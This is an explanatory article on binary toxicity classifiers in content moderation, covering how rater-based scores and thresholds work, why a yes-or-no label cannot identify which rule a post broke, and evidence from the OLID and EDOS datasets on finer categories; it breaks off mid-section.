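# Binary Toxicity Classifiers and the Missing Rule: What a Yes-or-No Label Leaves Out of Content Moderation

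## What a toxicity classifier outputs and what a moderator has to decide

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on a website and what happens to the others. Busy sites receive more comments than their staff can read, so many use a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates whether a text is rude, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive. A binary toxicity classifier outputs one of two labels, toxic or not toxic.

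Moderators usually work from a list of written rules. A site may forbid threats in one rule and insults in another, allow swearing, and ban advertising. A moderator who removes a post under a particular rule has to know that the post broke that rule, and can't tell this from the label "toxic". Researchers have studied how much this matters to moderators and to the people whose posts are removed, and some of their findings favour the yes-or-no label.

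### From raters' answers to a label

Toxicity has no settled definition. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) reviewed 140 publications and found that researchers don't share an understanding of what the various kinds of toxic content are. One influential definition comes from Jigsaw, a part of Google that builds tools against online abuse. Its paper *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Because this definition is based on the effect on readers rather than a list of forbidden acts, a threat, a slur and a sneer at someone's spelling can all qualify.

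To turn a definition into labels, developers first ask people to judge comments. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the full process for a narrower target, personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages. At least ten crowdworkers read each of 115,737 comments and answered whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. If seven out of ten saw an attack, the comment got the value 0.7. Developers build toxicity datasets in much the same way. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) describes the simplest version, in which crowdworkers answer "Is this text toxic?" and the share of yes answers becomes the score.

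A model then learns to predict that share from the text alone. During training it incurs a penalty for each comment, the cross-entropy:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is the share of raters who applied the label, and p is the model's prediction. For a comment with y = 0.7, the penalty is 0.61 if the model predicts 0.7 and 0.93 if it predicts 0.95, so training moves the model's prediction towards the raters' actual split. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried rounding each comment's share to the majority view, which turns 0.7 into 1. Models trained on the unrounded shares did better, even at predicting the majority view.

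The trained model gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1, and comments that score above a chosen threshold count as toxic. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425 because, at that threshold, the number of harmless comments flagged roughly equaled the number of attacks missed. Coral, a comment system for news sites, came with a default of 0.8. A comment that scores 0.6 is therefore acceptable under Coral's default but toxic on a site that applies a threshold of 0.5 to the same scores.

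### Four outputs for one post

Suppose that a member of a gardening forum writes: "Only a damn idiot prunes roses in July. My pruning guide is £5, link in my profile." The forum is invented, and so are its rules. Rule 2 forbids insulting other members and rule 6 forbids selling outside the marketplace thread. No rule forbids swearing. A moderation tool could produce four quite different things for this post:

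| Output | Question | Result for the rose post |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | Is it toxic? | Toxic |
| Severity score | How bad is it? | Low |
| Toxicity categories | Which kinds of toxic content does it contain? | Insult, profanity |
| Named rule | Which of the forum's rules does it break? | Rules 2 and 6 |

A toxicity classifier's score is a probability, though people often read it as a measure of severity. The documentation of Perspective, Jigsaw's free service for scoring comments, explains that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight people in ten would find the comment toxic. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore outscore a veiled threat that half of readers miss. A GitHub user quoted that passage and asked whether the scores from Detoxify, a free set of toxicity models, were also probabilities or showed the extent of the toxicity. The reply was that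 they were probabilities and that 0.7 was a reasonable first threshold. *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, a Scientific American article by Detoxify's makers, Laura Hanu, James Thewlis and Sasha Haco of the moderation company Unitary, gives an example of a high score for a sentence no one would call severe. "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7 percent, and the same sentence without "stupid" scored 0.05 percent.

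Severity needs its own scale, such as the one in Microsoft's *content filter severity levels*. The company's filter sorts harmful content into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each as safe, low, medium or high.

Toxicity categories are easy to confuse with rules because the two often share names. A toxicity category is a kind of toxic content that a dataset or model defines, and it is the same on every site that uses the tool. A rule is something that one platform or community has written and enforces. The rose post contains profanity, which breaks no rule of this forum, and an advertisement, which breaks rule 6 but belongs to no toxicity category. One rule can also cover several categories, as "be civil" covers insults, threats and attacks on someone's religion. A post can also break a rule and still get a very low toxicity score. Piedras and colleagues wrote a line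 of blackmail that offered to keep a secret in return for obedience, and Perspective scored it at 11.6 percent.

A moderation system therefore has to decide whether a post breaks any rule (violation detection) and which rule it breaks (rule identification). A toxicity label does not separate these two jobs. A toxicity classifier can roughly substitute for violation detection where the rules concern abuse, but it does not help with rule 6.

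Tools that do output categories use one of two designs. Multi-class classification assigns exactly one category, so the rose post would have to be either an insult or profanity. Multi-label classification assigns every category that applies. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a multi-label model whose last layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number per category. Each number has its own yes-or-no penalty in training. A high number for insult therefore doesn't reduce the number for profanity, whereas in a typical multi-class model the numbers must add up to one, so a higher number for one category leaves less for the others. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two terms. Shahi and Majchrzak use "multilabel" for a scheme in which a post can receive only one of three labels: hateful, offensive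 but not hateful, or neither.

### Where the categories came from

Perspective grew out of Conversation AI, a research project that Jigsaw helped start in 2017. According to the Scientific American article, a common complaint was that Perspective's general toxicity score did not suit sites with different needs, since some wanted to find threats and did not mind profanity, while others wanted the reverse. Jigsaw responded in 2018 with a public competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The announcement, copied in GitHub's *toxic comments classification*, acknowledged that users could not select the types of toxicity they cared about and called for a "multi-headed model" that could tell them apart. The training data were Wikipedia comments with six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate.

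Most later category lists in this family are variations on those six. The 2019 competition used Civil Comments, an archive of about 1.8 million comments from news sites, and added a category for sexually explicit content. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) explains that each of the seven categories has its own share of positive votes, so a comment can score 0.8 for toxicity, 0.7 for insult and 0 for threat. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists a "flagship" toxicity score and six others, for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. Unitary created Detoxify because it found that none of the competition's entrants had released a trained model. Detoxify's models also output the competition's categories.

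Category outputs were available early and free, but researchers and users kept reducing them to one number. Wulczyn and colleagues let crowdworkers mark whether an attack was aimed at the recipient or a third party, but didn't use that information. Borkan and colleagues asked raters about subtypes of toxicity but analysed only toxicity. The training data for the 2020 competition included all the earlier labels, but Jigsaw ranked entries on toxicity alone, according to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*. The sample request in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* fetches only the toxicity score.

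There were decent reasons for relying on a single toxicity score. The documentation of the *perspective package*, a tool for querying the service, warns that the finer-grained models were trained on less data than the main one and tested less thoroughly. A single score is also enough to measure how much abuse a site has, or whether a model treats comments about gay people unfairly.

Researchers still reduce toxicity ratings to yes-or-no labels, even as early tools shut down. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) note that Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and they too count a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters do. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) took 28,000 comments from Civil Comments, cut the toxicity scores at 0.5 and trained a classifier on the two resulting labels. They describe this as the normal set-up for real moderation. To help moderators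 understand a flag, they used two methods that highlight the words behind it. In the rose post, such a method might highlight "idiot", but the moderator would still have to connect the word to rule 2, and nothing would point them to rule 6.

### Precision, recall and F1

Dhara and Sheth's results make a convenient example of how researchers grade such a classifier. They tested it on 4,000 comments, of which raters had judged 316 toxic:

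| | Classifier flagged it | Classifier did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 196 | 120 |
| Not toxic | 118 | 3,566 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right. The classifier flagged 314 comments, of which 196 were toxic, so precision is 196/314, or 0.62. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flagged, which is 196/316, also 0.62. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is again 0.62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5.

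Accuracy, the share of all comments that the classifier labeled correctly, is much higher here, at 0.94. But because toxic comments are rare, a program that never flagged anything would reach 0.92 on the same test, so precision and recall are more useful. Both also depend on the threshold. Raising it usually increases precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately balanced the two kinds of error and got 0.63 for both precision and recall.

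All these figures concern the choice between toxic and not toxic. A flag on the rose post would count as correct whether the moderator cited rule 2, rule 6 or a rule against threats.

### From flag to appeal

Some uses of a toxicity score never involve a rule. Perspective API suggests that publishers show the score to commenters as feedback, or let readers filter out what they do not want to see. The rule becomes important when a platform acts against a post. Platforms differ in the details, but a typical pipeline runs like this:

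1. Automatic removal. Software deletes posts whose score is above a high threshold, say 0.95. The software needs only the score.
2. Review queue. Posts with middling scores wait for a person. Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023) advertised severity scores as a way to limit and prioritise what moderators have to review. Nobody needs the rule yet, though a site that wants its moderators to read threats first needs categories.
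3. Human decision. The moderator needs the rule, both to judge whether the post breaks it and to choose the penalty. On the gardening forum an insult might earn a warning, while an advertisement might simply move to the marketplace thread.
4. Notice to the user. Whoever writes the notice needs the rule in order to give a reason, and EU law obliges platforms to give one.
5. Appeal. The user needs the rule to contest the decision, and the person who reviews it needs to know which rule the first moderator applied.

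A plain detector can do a lot of good at the front of this pipeline. Wikipedia has a clear policy against personal attacks, and its administrators can warn or block people who break it. Yet Wulczyn and colleagues estimated that only 17.9 percent of the attacks made in 2015 led to a warning or a block within a week. Administrators may have seen some of the other attacks and chosen not to act, but a yes-or-no flag would help them find the ones they missed.

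A moderator who opens the rose post from the queue can identify the rule it broke, though this takes time and the moderator may be wrong. If the software deletes the post automatically, the platform has to notify the rose grower before anyone has identified a rule. It can send a vague message about its community guidelines or have software guess the rule. If the rose grower appeals, the reviewer will have to work out for the first time whether the forum removed an insult or an advertisement.

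## The argument from theory: what is lost when all violations share one label

The reviewer who handles the rose grower's appeal can't get from the label "toxic" back to rule 2 or rule 6, because different violations produce the same label. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, give a notation that makes the loss easy to see. A forum has m rules. The full answer for a post is a number

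y ∈ {0, 1, ..., m}

where 0 means that the post breaks no rule, 1 means that it breaks rule 1, and so on. Rule identification means finding y. Violation detection means finding only v, where

v = 0 if y = 0, and v = 1 otherwise

Anyone who knows y can work out v, but knowing v is enough to work out y only if the post breaks no rule or the forum has only one rule. If the gardening forum has six rules, v = 1 leaves six possible values of y, even when the detector is perfect. *Beyond Content* (2026), which tests classifiers on recorded speech, describes one such system, which had high binary accuracy but could not tell one type of toxicity from another.

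Mazzoni and Failla distinguish a toxicity label even from v, giving it a separate symbol, h, which involves no rules. The rose grower's advertisement on its own would have v = 1 and h = 0.

In this notation, y can hold only one rule, but the rose post breaks two. Mazzoni and Failla had to drop 175 sentences from one of their test sets because each fell under several policies. To cover such posts, the answer has to be a set of rules, and six rules can form 63 non-empty sets. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) relabelled three test sets with 15 overlapping categories for this reason. It is hard to say how often real posts break several rules. Dong, She and colleagues (2026) built *GMP*, a set of test posts for moderation models. In it, 81 percent of the violating posts break more than one rule, but the researchers had a language model merge short fragments into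 single posts to get such cases.

### How much a correct flag leaves open

*Content Moderation*, a tutorial from Cohere, a company that sells language models, shows how a single label hides the differences between violations. It gives a model ten comments from a gaming chat as examples, and the ones marked toxic include "I will honestly kill you", "get rekt moron" and an anti-gay slur. The model then labels five new comments correctly, but it gives "this game sucks, you suck" and "put your neck in a noose" the same toxic label.

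An invented example puts a number on what is missing. A classifier flags 1,000 posts, all of them correctly. Of these, 500 are insults, 250 are hate speech, 150 are sexual content, 60 are threats and 40 encourage self-harm. Each post has one category and each category has its own rule. The standard measure of the remaining uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of flagged posts in category i. The five terms are 0.50, 0.50, 0.41, 0.24 and 0.19, so H is about 1.84 bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. H would be 2.32 bits if the five categories were equally common, and zero if all flagged posts fell into one category.

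A moderator could check each flagged post for an insult, then hate speech, then sexual content, then a threat, stopping at the first match. This takes one check for an insult and four for a threat, with an average of 1.85 per post. A program given only the label can't make any of these checks. Its best guess is always the most common rule, the one against insults, which is correct for 500 of the 1,000 posts. The other 500 include every threat and every post that encourages self-harm.

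### One action for every flag

Entropy treats all confusions between categories as equally bad, but mistaking a threat for an insult is clearly worse than mistaking sexual content for hate speech. Suppose the platform can warn the author, remove the post, or escalate it, which means removing it and alerting an emergency team. The table uses invented numbers to score how bad each action is for a post in each category, with 0 for the action that suits the category.

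| Category | Posts | Warn | Remove | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 500 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Hate speech | 250 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Sexual content | 150 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Threat | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 40 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total if all 1,000 get this action** | | **6,600** | **3,500** | **9,000** |

With only the binary label, the platform has to treat all flagged posts alike, and its best policy is to remove everything, for a total loss of 3,500. If it knew each post's category, it could choose the right action every time and reduce the loss to zero. Only 100 posts, the threats and self-harm posts, account for 3,000 of the 3,500.

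The gain shrinks quickly when the model gets categories wrong. If its only errors are to label 70 of those 100 urgent posts as insults, the platform sends 70 warnings where it needed an emergency team. At a cost of 50 each, the total is back at 3,500, even though the model is right about 93 percent of the posts. Errors in the other direction cost much less. The model could label 350 insults as threats, and be right only 65 percent of the time, before the total reached 3,500. A category model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it beats a binary label.

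In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) noted that a call to kill all members of a group can have different repercussions from a claim that its members are dishonest. They therefore gave OpenAI's moderation model a general category for hateful content and a separate one for hateful content that threatens or calls for violence.

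### Proposals to split the concept

Researchers had been asking for finer distinctions since well before then. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, started from a muddle in the literature: some messages that one dataset called hate speech were merely offensive or derogatory in others. They proposed sorting abuse by two questions. Is it directed at a particular person or entity, or generalised to a whole group? And is it explicit or implicit? Their examples, two of them shortened here, show how little the four kinds have in common:

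| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "Go kill yourself" | A mocking compliment to a boy about his visit to a beauty salon |
| Generalised | A call to kill all gay people in a city | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

Different kinds of abuse also call for different detection methods. A list of slurs finds much explicit abuse, but it misses users who agree to write "skype" when they mean Jews. Names and user tags help a program find the target of directed abuse, while detecting generalised abuse may require a separate vocabulary for each group it attacks. Waseem and colleagues argued that a single label forces a model to learn all these kinds as one category, and that narrower systems might do better. They based this argument on earlier studies and did not test it themselves.

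*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) did test a split, though a different one, between incivility (a rude tone) and intolerance (an attack on groups or on pluralism). It separately labelled 2,030 memes for each, using a dataset that marks memes only as hateful or not. Of these memes, 31 percent were both rude and intolerant, 13 percent were only rude, and 6 percent were only intolerant. Models trained on the single hateful label missed harmful memes far more often than they flagged harmless ones. Training on the finer labels cut the gap between the two error rates from 0.74 to 0.42 for one model and from 0.54 to 0.28 for another. So the finer labels improved detection, which is more than the argument about naming rules requires.

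Banko, MacKeen and Ray (2020), in *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, wrote for moderators more than for model builders. They worked at Sentropy, a company that made moderation software, and compared the published policies of six large platforms with a human rights treaty and advice from health experts and civil society groups. The result has four broad groups:

- hate and harassment, which includes insults, threats and doxing (publishing someone's private details)
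- self-inflicted harm, such as the promotion of eating disorders
- ideological harm, which covers extremism and misinformation
- exploitation, which covers scams, sexual services and child sexual abuse material

Much of this list lies outside toxicity as Jigsaw defines it. A scam can be perfectly courteous.

Banko and colleagues advised against defining a class by words like "toxic" or by whether a comment "would make you leave a conversation", because annotators interpret such phrases differently. They also wanted to separate content that has different consequences. In most countries platforms must report child sexual abuse material to the police, whereas an insult that uses sexual words is unlikely to have legal consequences, so a single class for "sexual content" would mix posts that need very different handling. Their classes can overlap. A post that calls for someone to be shot and refers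 to that person with a racial slur is both a threat of violence and an identity attack, while "Time to shoot up this school" is only a threat.

These proposals are compatible with yes-or-no questions, because the information is lost by combining all the rules into one question. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 datasets and ranked label schemes by how much detail they hold. A binary label for one broad category, such as abuse or not abuse, ranks lowest, and they warn that it can produce classifiers too vague for many uses. A binary label for a single well-defined kind of abuse, such as Islamophobia, ranks two levels higher. In Mazzoni and Failla's terms, this is close to a forum with one rule, where v determines y. A separate yes-or-no classifier for each of the m rules would show which rules a post breaks, even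 when it breaks several.

### Doubts about toxicity itself

Some critics argue that toxicity is too crude a concept to measure at all. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large test suite, acknowledges the criticism that toxicity research is reductive and remote from real uses, but still tests toxicity detection by asking models "Is the passage above toxic?"

In *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) object to the standard definition of toxicity, which is based on whether a comment would make people leave a discussion. They argue that this leaves out who was hurt and how, since people who meet slights every day may stay in the discussion and still suffer from them. The definition also suits a company that wants to keep users on its site, and it works badly for speech whose meaning depends on who is talking to whom.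 For example, drag queens greet each other with slurs and mock insults, partly to build a thick skin against real ones, and earlier research found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to tweets containing such language. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) concludes more generally that the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on who interprets them and in what setting.

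*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found several problems. The premise that toxicity drives people away is doubtful, since in one experiment users spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds. The published definition describes a toxic comment as both rude and likely to make people leave, but raters were told that either condition was enough. Researchers then used the score to measure related things, such as hate speech and political incivility. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no score threshold gave an F1 above 0.33 against human judgments of incivility.

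These criticisms only partly support splitting the label. Díaz and colleagues object to missing context, and a classifier given one tweet at a time lacks that context whether its label is "toxic" or "insult". It could still mislabel a drag queen's greeting, and calling the greeting an identity attack might be more insulting than calling it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found Perspective's finer categories as poorly specified as its main one, because Jigsaw gave each a one-sentence definition and never said how they differ or whether the list is complete.

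### The case for a single label

A binary label would be enough if removal were the right response to all five categories in the cost table, because the platform would then remove every flagged post whatever its category. A small forum whose owner deletes anything nasty without explanation is in that position.

A binary classifier can sort a moderation queue so that likely violations come before harmless posts, but it is less effective at putting urgent violations first. If 1,000 posts are flagged, 100 of them may be threats or self-harm posts. Moderators who have time to review only 100 flagged posts, in an order unrelated to category, will see about 10 of those urgent ones.

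A more practical argument for a single label is that the categories that matter most are often the rarest, so examples are hard to collect. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04 percent of the user prompts they sampled, which means someone reading prompts at random would go through about 2.5 million to find 1,000 examples. Pooling the categories avoids this problem. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combined sixteen datasets in four languages by reducing every label to hate or neutral, which meant merging "offensive" into "hate" in three of them. It calls this a simplification and warns that it may inflate recall on some of the datasets.

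Vidgen and Derczynski note that a classifier may perform badly if it is trained on a category that mixes different things, or on fine categories with too few examples. They add that detailed schemes help only if annotators can apply them consistently. The meme dataset that Herrmann and colleagues relabelled originally had only one label because its creators found the line between hateful and offensive "murky". Markov and colleagues, however, found that subcategories reduced disagreement among their annotators.

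There are ways to get some of the benefits of both coarse and fine labels. Markov and colleagues used their existing model to pick out likely violations for people to label, which found up to 22 times more undesired content than random sampling. *Leveraging Multi-domain, Heterogeneous Data using Deep Multitask Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) suggests using a binary classifier as a first filter and training a finer one on the content it flags. Herrmann and colleagues got their best overall results by training on coarse and fine labels together.

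The last argument for the single label is that naming the wrong rule can do harm. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the legal provision each post broke. One group of 150 saw a single provision suggested by an AI, with a short reason. In this group, 86.7 percent chose correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46.0 percent did when it was wrong. Plausible errors, such as suggesting the law on incitement to crime for a post that broke the law on hate speech, did the most damage. Irrelevant provisions did the least, presumably because people could see that they didn't fit.

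The participants were ordinary users, and a trained moderator might resist a bad suggestion better. But persuasive writing makes a bad suggestion harder to resist. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) found that explanations from an early language model could lead people to misjudge roughly 20 percent of tweets.

How the software offers the rule matters too. Sekwenz and colleagues showed another 150 people arguments for and against several provisions, without preselecting one. This group chose correctly 82.0 percent of the time when the AI's arguments favoured the right provision and 74.0 percent when they favoured a wrong one. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the single suggestion gives better results than the arguments only if the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time. However, people take longer to decide with the arguments.

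### Human review and automatic removal

How much the missing rule matters depends on whether a person reviews the flag or the software removes the post immediately. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) describes immediate removal for high-confidence flags on social media.

Reviewers can recover most of the 1.84 bits missing from the classifier's output by reading the post. This takes a couple of questions for a typical post and more for a difficult one, and reviewers have to repeat the work for every post in the queue.

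When the software removes a post automatically, no one establishes a reason unless the author appeals. Citing the most common rule would give 500 of the 1,000 authors in the example a false reason. The platform could run a second model after each removal to name the rule, but the decision to remove the post didn't depend on that rule. The second model might also find that the post broke no rule, after the platform has already deleted it.

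A score of 0.99 means that a post is almost certainly toxic, but it's no better than a score of 0.6 for telling an insult from a threat. A bare label therefore leaves out the kind of violation even in confident removals, where it looks most adequate because the classifier is most often right.

### Why "insult" is not a rule

A classifier that outputs categories removes much of this uncertainty, but it still doesn't output y, because whether a text breaks a rule also depends on where someone posts it, whom it concerns and what exceptions the community allows. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) argues that detecting toxicity and hate speech on Reddit is not enough to capture the varied norms of its communities.

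For their test, Dong and colleagues wrote different rules for four imaginary sites. The shopping site forbids all insults in its reviews. The esports chat forbids insults only if they are about gender, and the coding forum only if they are about physical appearance. The news livestream has no rule against insults, though it forbids several kinds of hate. "You are an idiot" therefore breaks a rule only on the shopping site.

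Even the category's name can mislead, because definitions differ. The 2018 Kaggle competition counted any insulting comment about a person or group. Banko and colleagues count only insults to someone taking part in the conversation, and leave out celebrities. If a platform bought a tool built on one definition but wrote its rules around the other, it would cite the wrong rule, or no rule, for many posts about politicians.

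The simplest way to get from categories to rules is a lookup table, which on the gardening forum would match "insult" to rule 2. This works only while the category and the rule cover the same posts. Rule 2 protects other members, so a post that calls a television gardener an idiot would get the category "insult" and be matched to a rule it hadn't broken. To avoid this, a system has to check the post against each condition of the rule, including who the target is. A dataset called PLEAD marks the words in a post that meet such conditions. The table would also need rewriting whenever the forum changed its rules, and it would have no entry for rule 6.

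## Datasets with toxicity categories: how well people and models tell the kinds apart

A toxicity category helps a moderator only if it is usually the right one. Models learn categories from posts that people have labelled, so if people often disagree about where a post belongs, the model learns from contradictory examples. Several research teams have labelled the same posts both as offensive or not and by kind of offence. Their results show how agreement and accuracy change as the labels get finer.

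Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each call 20 percent of posts toxic. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on 68 percent of posts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 90 percent, kappa is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.

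The usual measure for models is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, so a category with 50 posts counts as much as one with 5,000.

### OLID: three questions about a tweet

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, took up Waseem and colleagues' distinction between abuse of individuals and abuse of groups. They released the Offensive Language Identification Dataset, or OLID, which contains 14,100 English tweets. Annotators answered up to three questions about each:

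- Is the tweet offensive? Swearing counts, even if it attacks nobody.
- If so, does it insult or threaten someone, or is it only swearing?
- If it insults or threatens, is the target an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation or an event?

The rose post would count as offensive and targeted, but an annotator might be unsure whether it insults one forum member or everyone who prunes in July. OLID also puts insults and threats under one label, so a model trained on it can't tell them apart.

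Two crowdworkers labelled each tweet. They agreed at every level about 60 percent of the time, and a third worker broke the tie for the rest. Zampieri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83, but only for the first level, from five annotators labelling 21 trial tweets. Neither figure measures agreement on the type or the target alone. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Social Media Posts in Marathi* (2022) applied the scheme to 3,611 Marathi tweets and reports a kappa of 0.79 on the three levels, from three native speakers.

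The creators of OLID then ran a competition, OffensEval, which *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes. It drew entries from 115 teams. Seven years later, Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, returned to the data with three copies of BERT, an older language model, each trained for one level. In all three sets of results, macro-F1 falls from each level to the next. The first row of the table is for comparison:

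| | Offensive or not | Targeted or not | Type of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common label | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Best model in the original paper | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Best competition entry | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Ren and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Some of the low scores on the last question come from the "other" target, a mixed category with only 395 training tweets. Both neural networks in the original paper scored zero on it. Teams that did well on one question also didn't always do well on the next. The team that won on the second question, using a keyword filter, had come 76th on the first.

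These scores somewhat overstate how well the models do at the finer levels, because the second and third questions covered only tweets that people had already judged offensive. A deployed system has to find those tweets itself. When Ren and colleagues ran their three models in sequence, about a fifth of the errors came from the first model, and the later models could not correct them.

### EDOS: sexism in four categories and eleven types

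The most detailed comparison of coarse and fine labels comes from a 2023 competition, Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS). Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, gathered 20,000 comments, half from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Random sampling would have found little sexism, so they picked comments using keywords and classifier scores, including Perspective's. Of the comments, 4,854, or 24 percent, counted as sexist, and each was also given one of four categories and one of eleven types. The numbers in brackets are training examples.

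| Category | Types |
|---|---|
| Threats, plans to harm and incitement (310) | Threats of harm (56); incitement and encouragement of harm (254) |
| Derogation (1,590) | Descriptive attacks (717); aggressive and emotive attacks (673); dehumanising attacks and sexual objectification (200) |
| Animosity (1,165) | Casual use of gendered slurs (637); stereotypes and supposedly fixed gender differences (417); backhanded compliments (64); condescending explanations or advice (47) |
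| Prejudiced discussion (333) | Support for mistreating individual women (75); support for discrimination against women as a group (258) |

Kirk and colleagues first tested crowdworkers on 200 comments whose correct labels they had already settled. By majority vote, seven crowdworkers correctly labeled 96 percent of the sexist comments, but they also labeled nearly all the harmless ones sexist. On the 57 sexist comments, they chose the right category 28 percent of the time and the right type 14 percent. The researchers therefore recruited and trained 19 women, whose majority vote was right for 96 percent of the binary labels, 84 percent of the categories and 72 percent of the types.

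There were only 57 comments, so each one shifts these last figures by almost two points, and the trained women had all passed a similar screening test. Even so, the gap is very large. Crowdworkers without training could barely do the finer task, and trained annotators still scored about twelve points lower at each step.

Three of the trained women labelled each comment in the full dataset. Experts decided if the three disagreed about whether a comment was sexist, or if all three chose different categories or types.

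The models' macro-F1 scores fell more steeply than the trained annotators' accuracy:

| | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common label | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Best baseline from the organisers | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Median entry | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Best entry | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

A different team won at each level, but scores also fell within a single team's work. Rallabandi, Singhal and Seth (2023), in *SSS at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, finished mid-table with scores of 0.84, 0.61 and 0.43 at the three levels.

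Kirk and colleagues examined the errors of the ten best systems. Among the categories, the systems often mistook derogation and animosity for each other, and they put many prejudiced discussion comments into one of those two. They rarely confused threats with anything else. Among the types, they mixed up descriptive attacks with stereotypes, which differ mainly in whether the generalisation is openly negative. They also mixed up aggressive attacks with casual slurs, because the two contain the same words and differ only in aim.

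The finer labels also show which kinds of sexism a yes-or-no detector misses. All ten systems gave the wrong binary label to the same 162 of the 4,000 test comments, and about 100 of these were sexist comments labeled harmless. Prejudiced discussion made up 16 percent of these missed comments but only 10 percent of all sexist comments, and animosity made up 41 percent of the missed comments but 34 percent of all sexist comments. Derogation made up only 34 percent of the missed comments but 47 percent of all sexist comments. The detectors were therefore more likely to miss a comment that excused discrimination or hinted at prejudice than an open insult, a difference that an F1 of 0.87 does not show.

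### Why the scores fall

Part of the fall is arithmetic. A program that always answers "derogation" is right for 47 percent of sexist comments, but it scores zero on the other three categories, so its macro-F1 is only 0.16. With eleven types the same trick yields 0.03. A rough way to allow for this is to measure how far a score has climbed from that floor towards a perfect 1:

(score − floor) / (1 − floor)

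On this scale, the best EDOS entries score 0.78, 0.68 and 0.55 instead of 0.87, 0.73 and 0.56. The drop from the binary label to the eleven types shrinks from 0.31 to 0.23, so the number of options accounts for perhaps a quarter of the original drop.

The rarity of some types explains some of the rest. A model can't learn much about condescending explanations from 47 examples, and macro-F1 gives that type the same weight as descriptive attacks, which have 717. In *Explaining Matters*, Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025) gave a language model each type's definition and asked it to write more examples. Together with a vote among several models, this raised macro-F1 on the eleven types by 4.1 points, whereas their best method for the binary label gained only 1.5. Most of the gap remained even with a few thousand synthetic comments.

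A category's rarity doesn't seem to fully explain how often systems misclassify it. Threats and prejudiced discussion are about equally rare, with 310 and 333 training comments, yet the best systems seldom confused threats with other categories and often misclassified prejudiced discussion. The worst confusions between types also involve common ones, each with more than 400 examples. Kirk and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the systems wrongly chose the largest type most often and the smallest least often. They say they can't fully separate the effect of imbalance from real similarity between the types.

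The annotators' own disagreements are better evidence of ambiguity, because a person who has read the guidelines doesn't need hundreds of examples of each type. Khan and colleagues counted how often the three annotators agreed on the type of each sexist comment in the test set. Five of the eleven types show the range:

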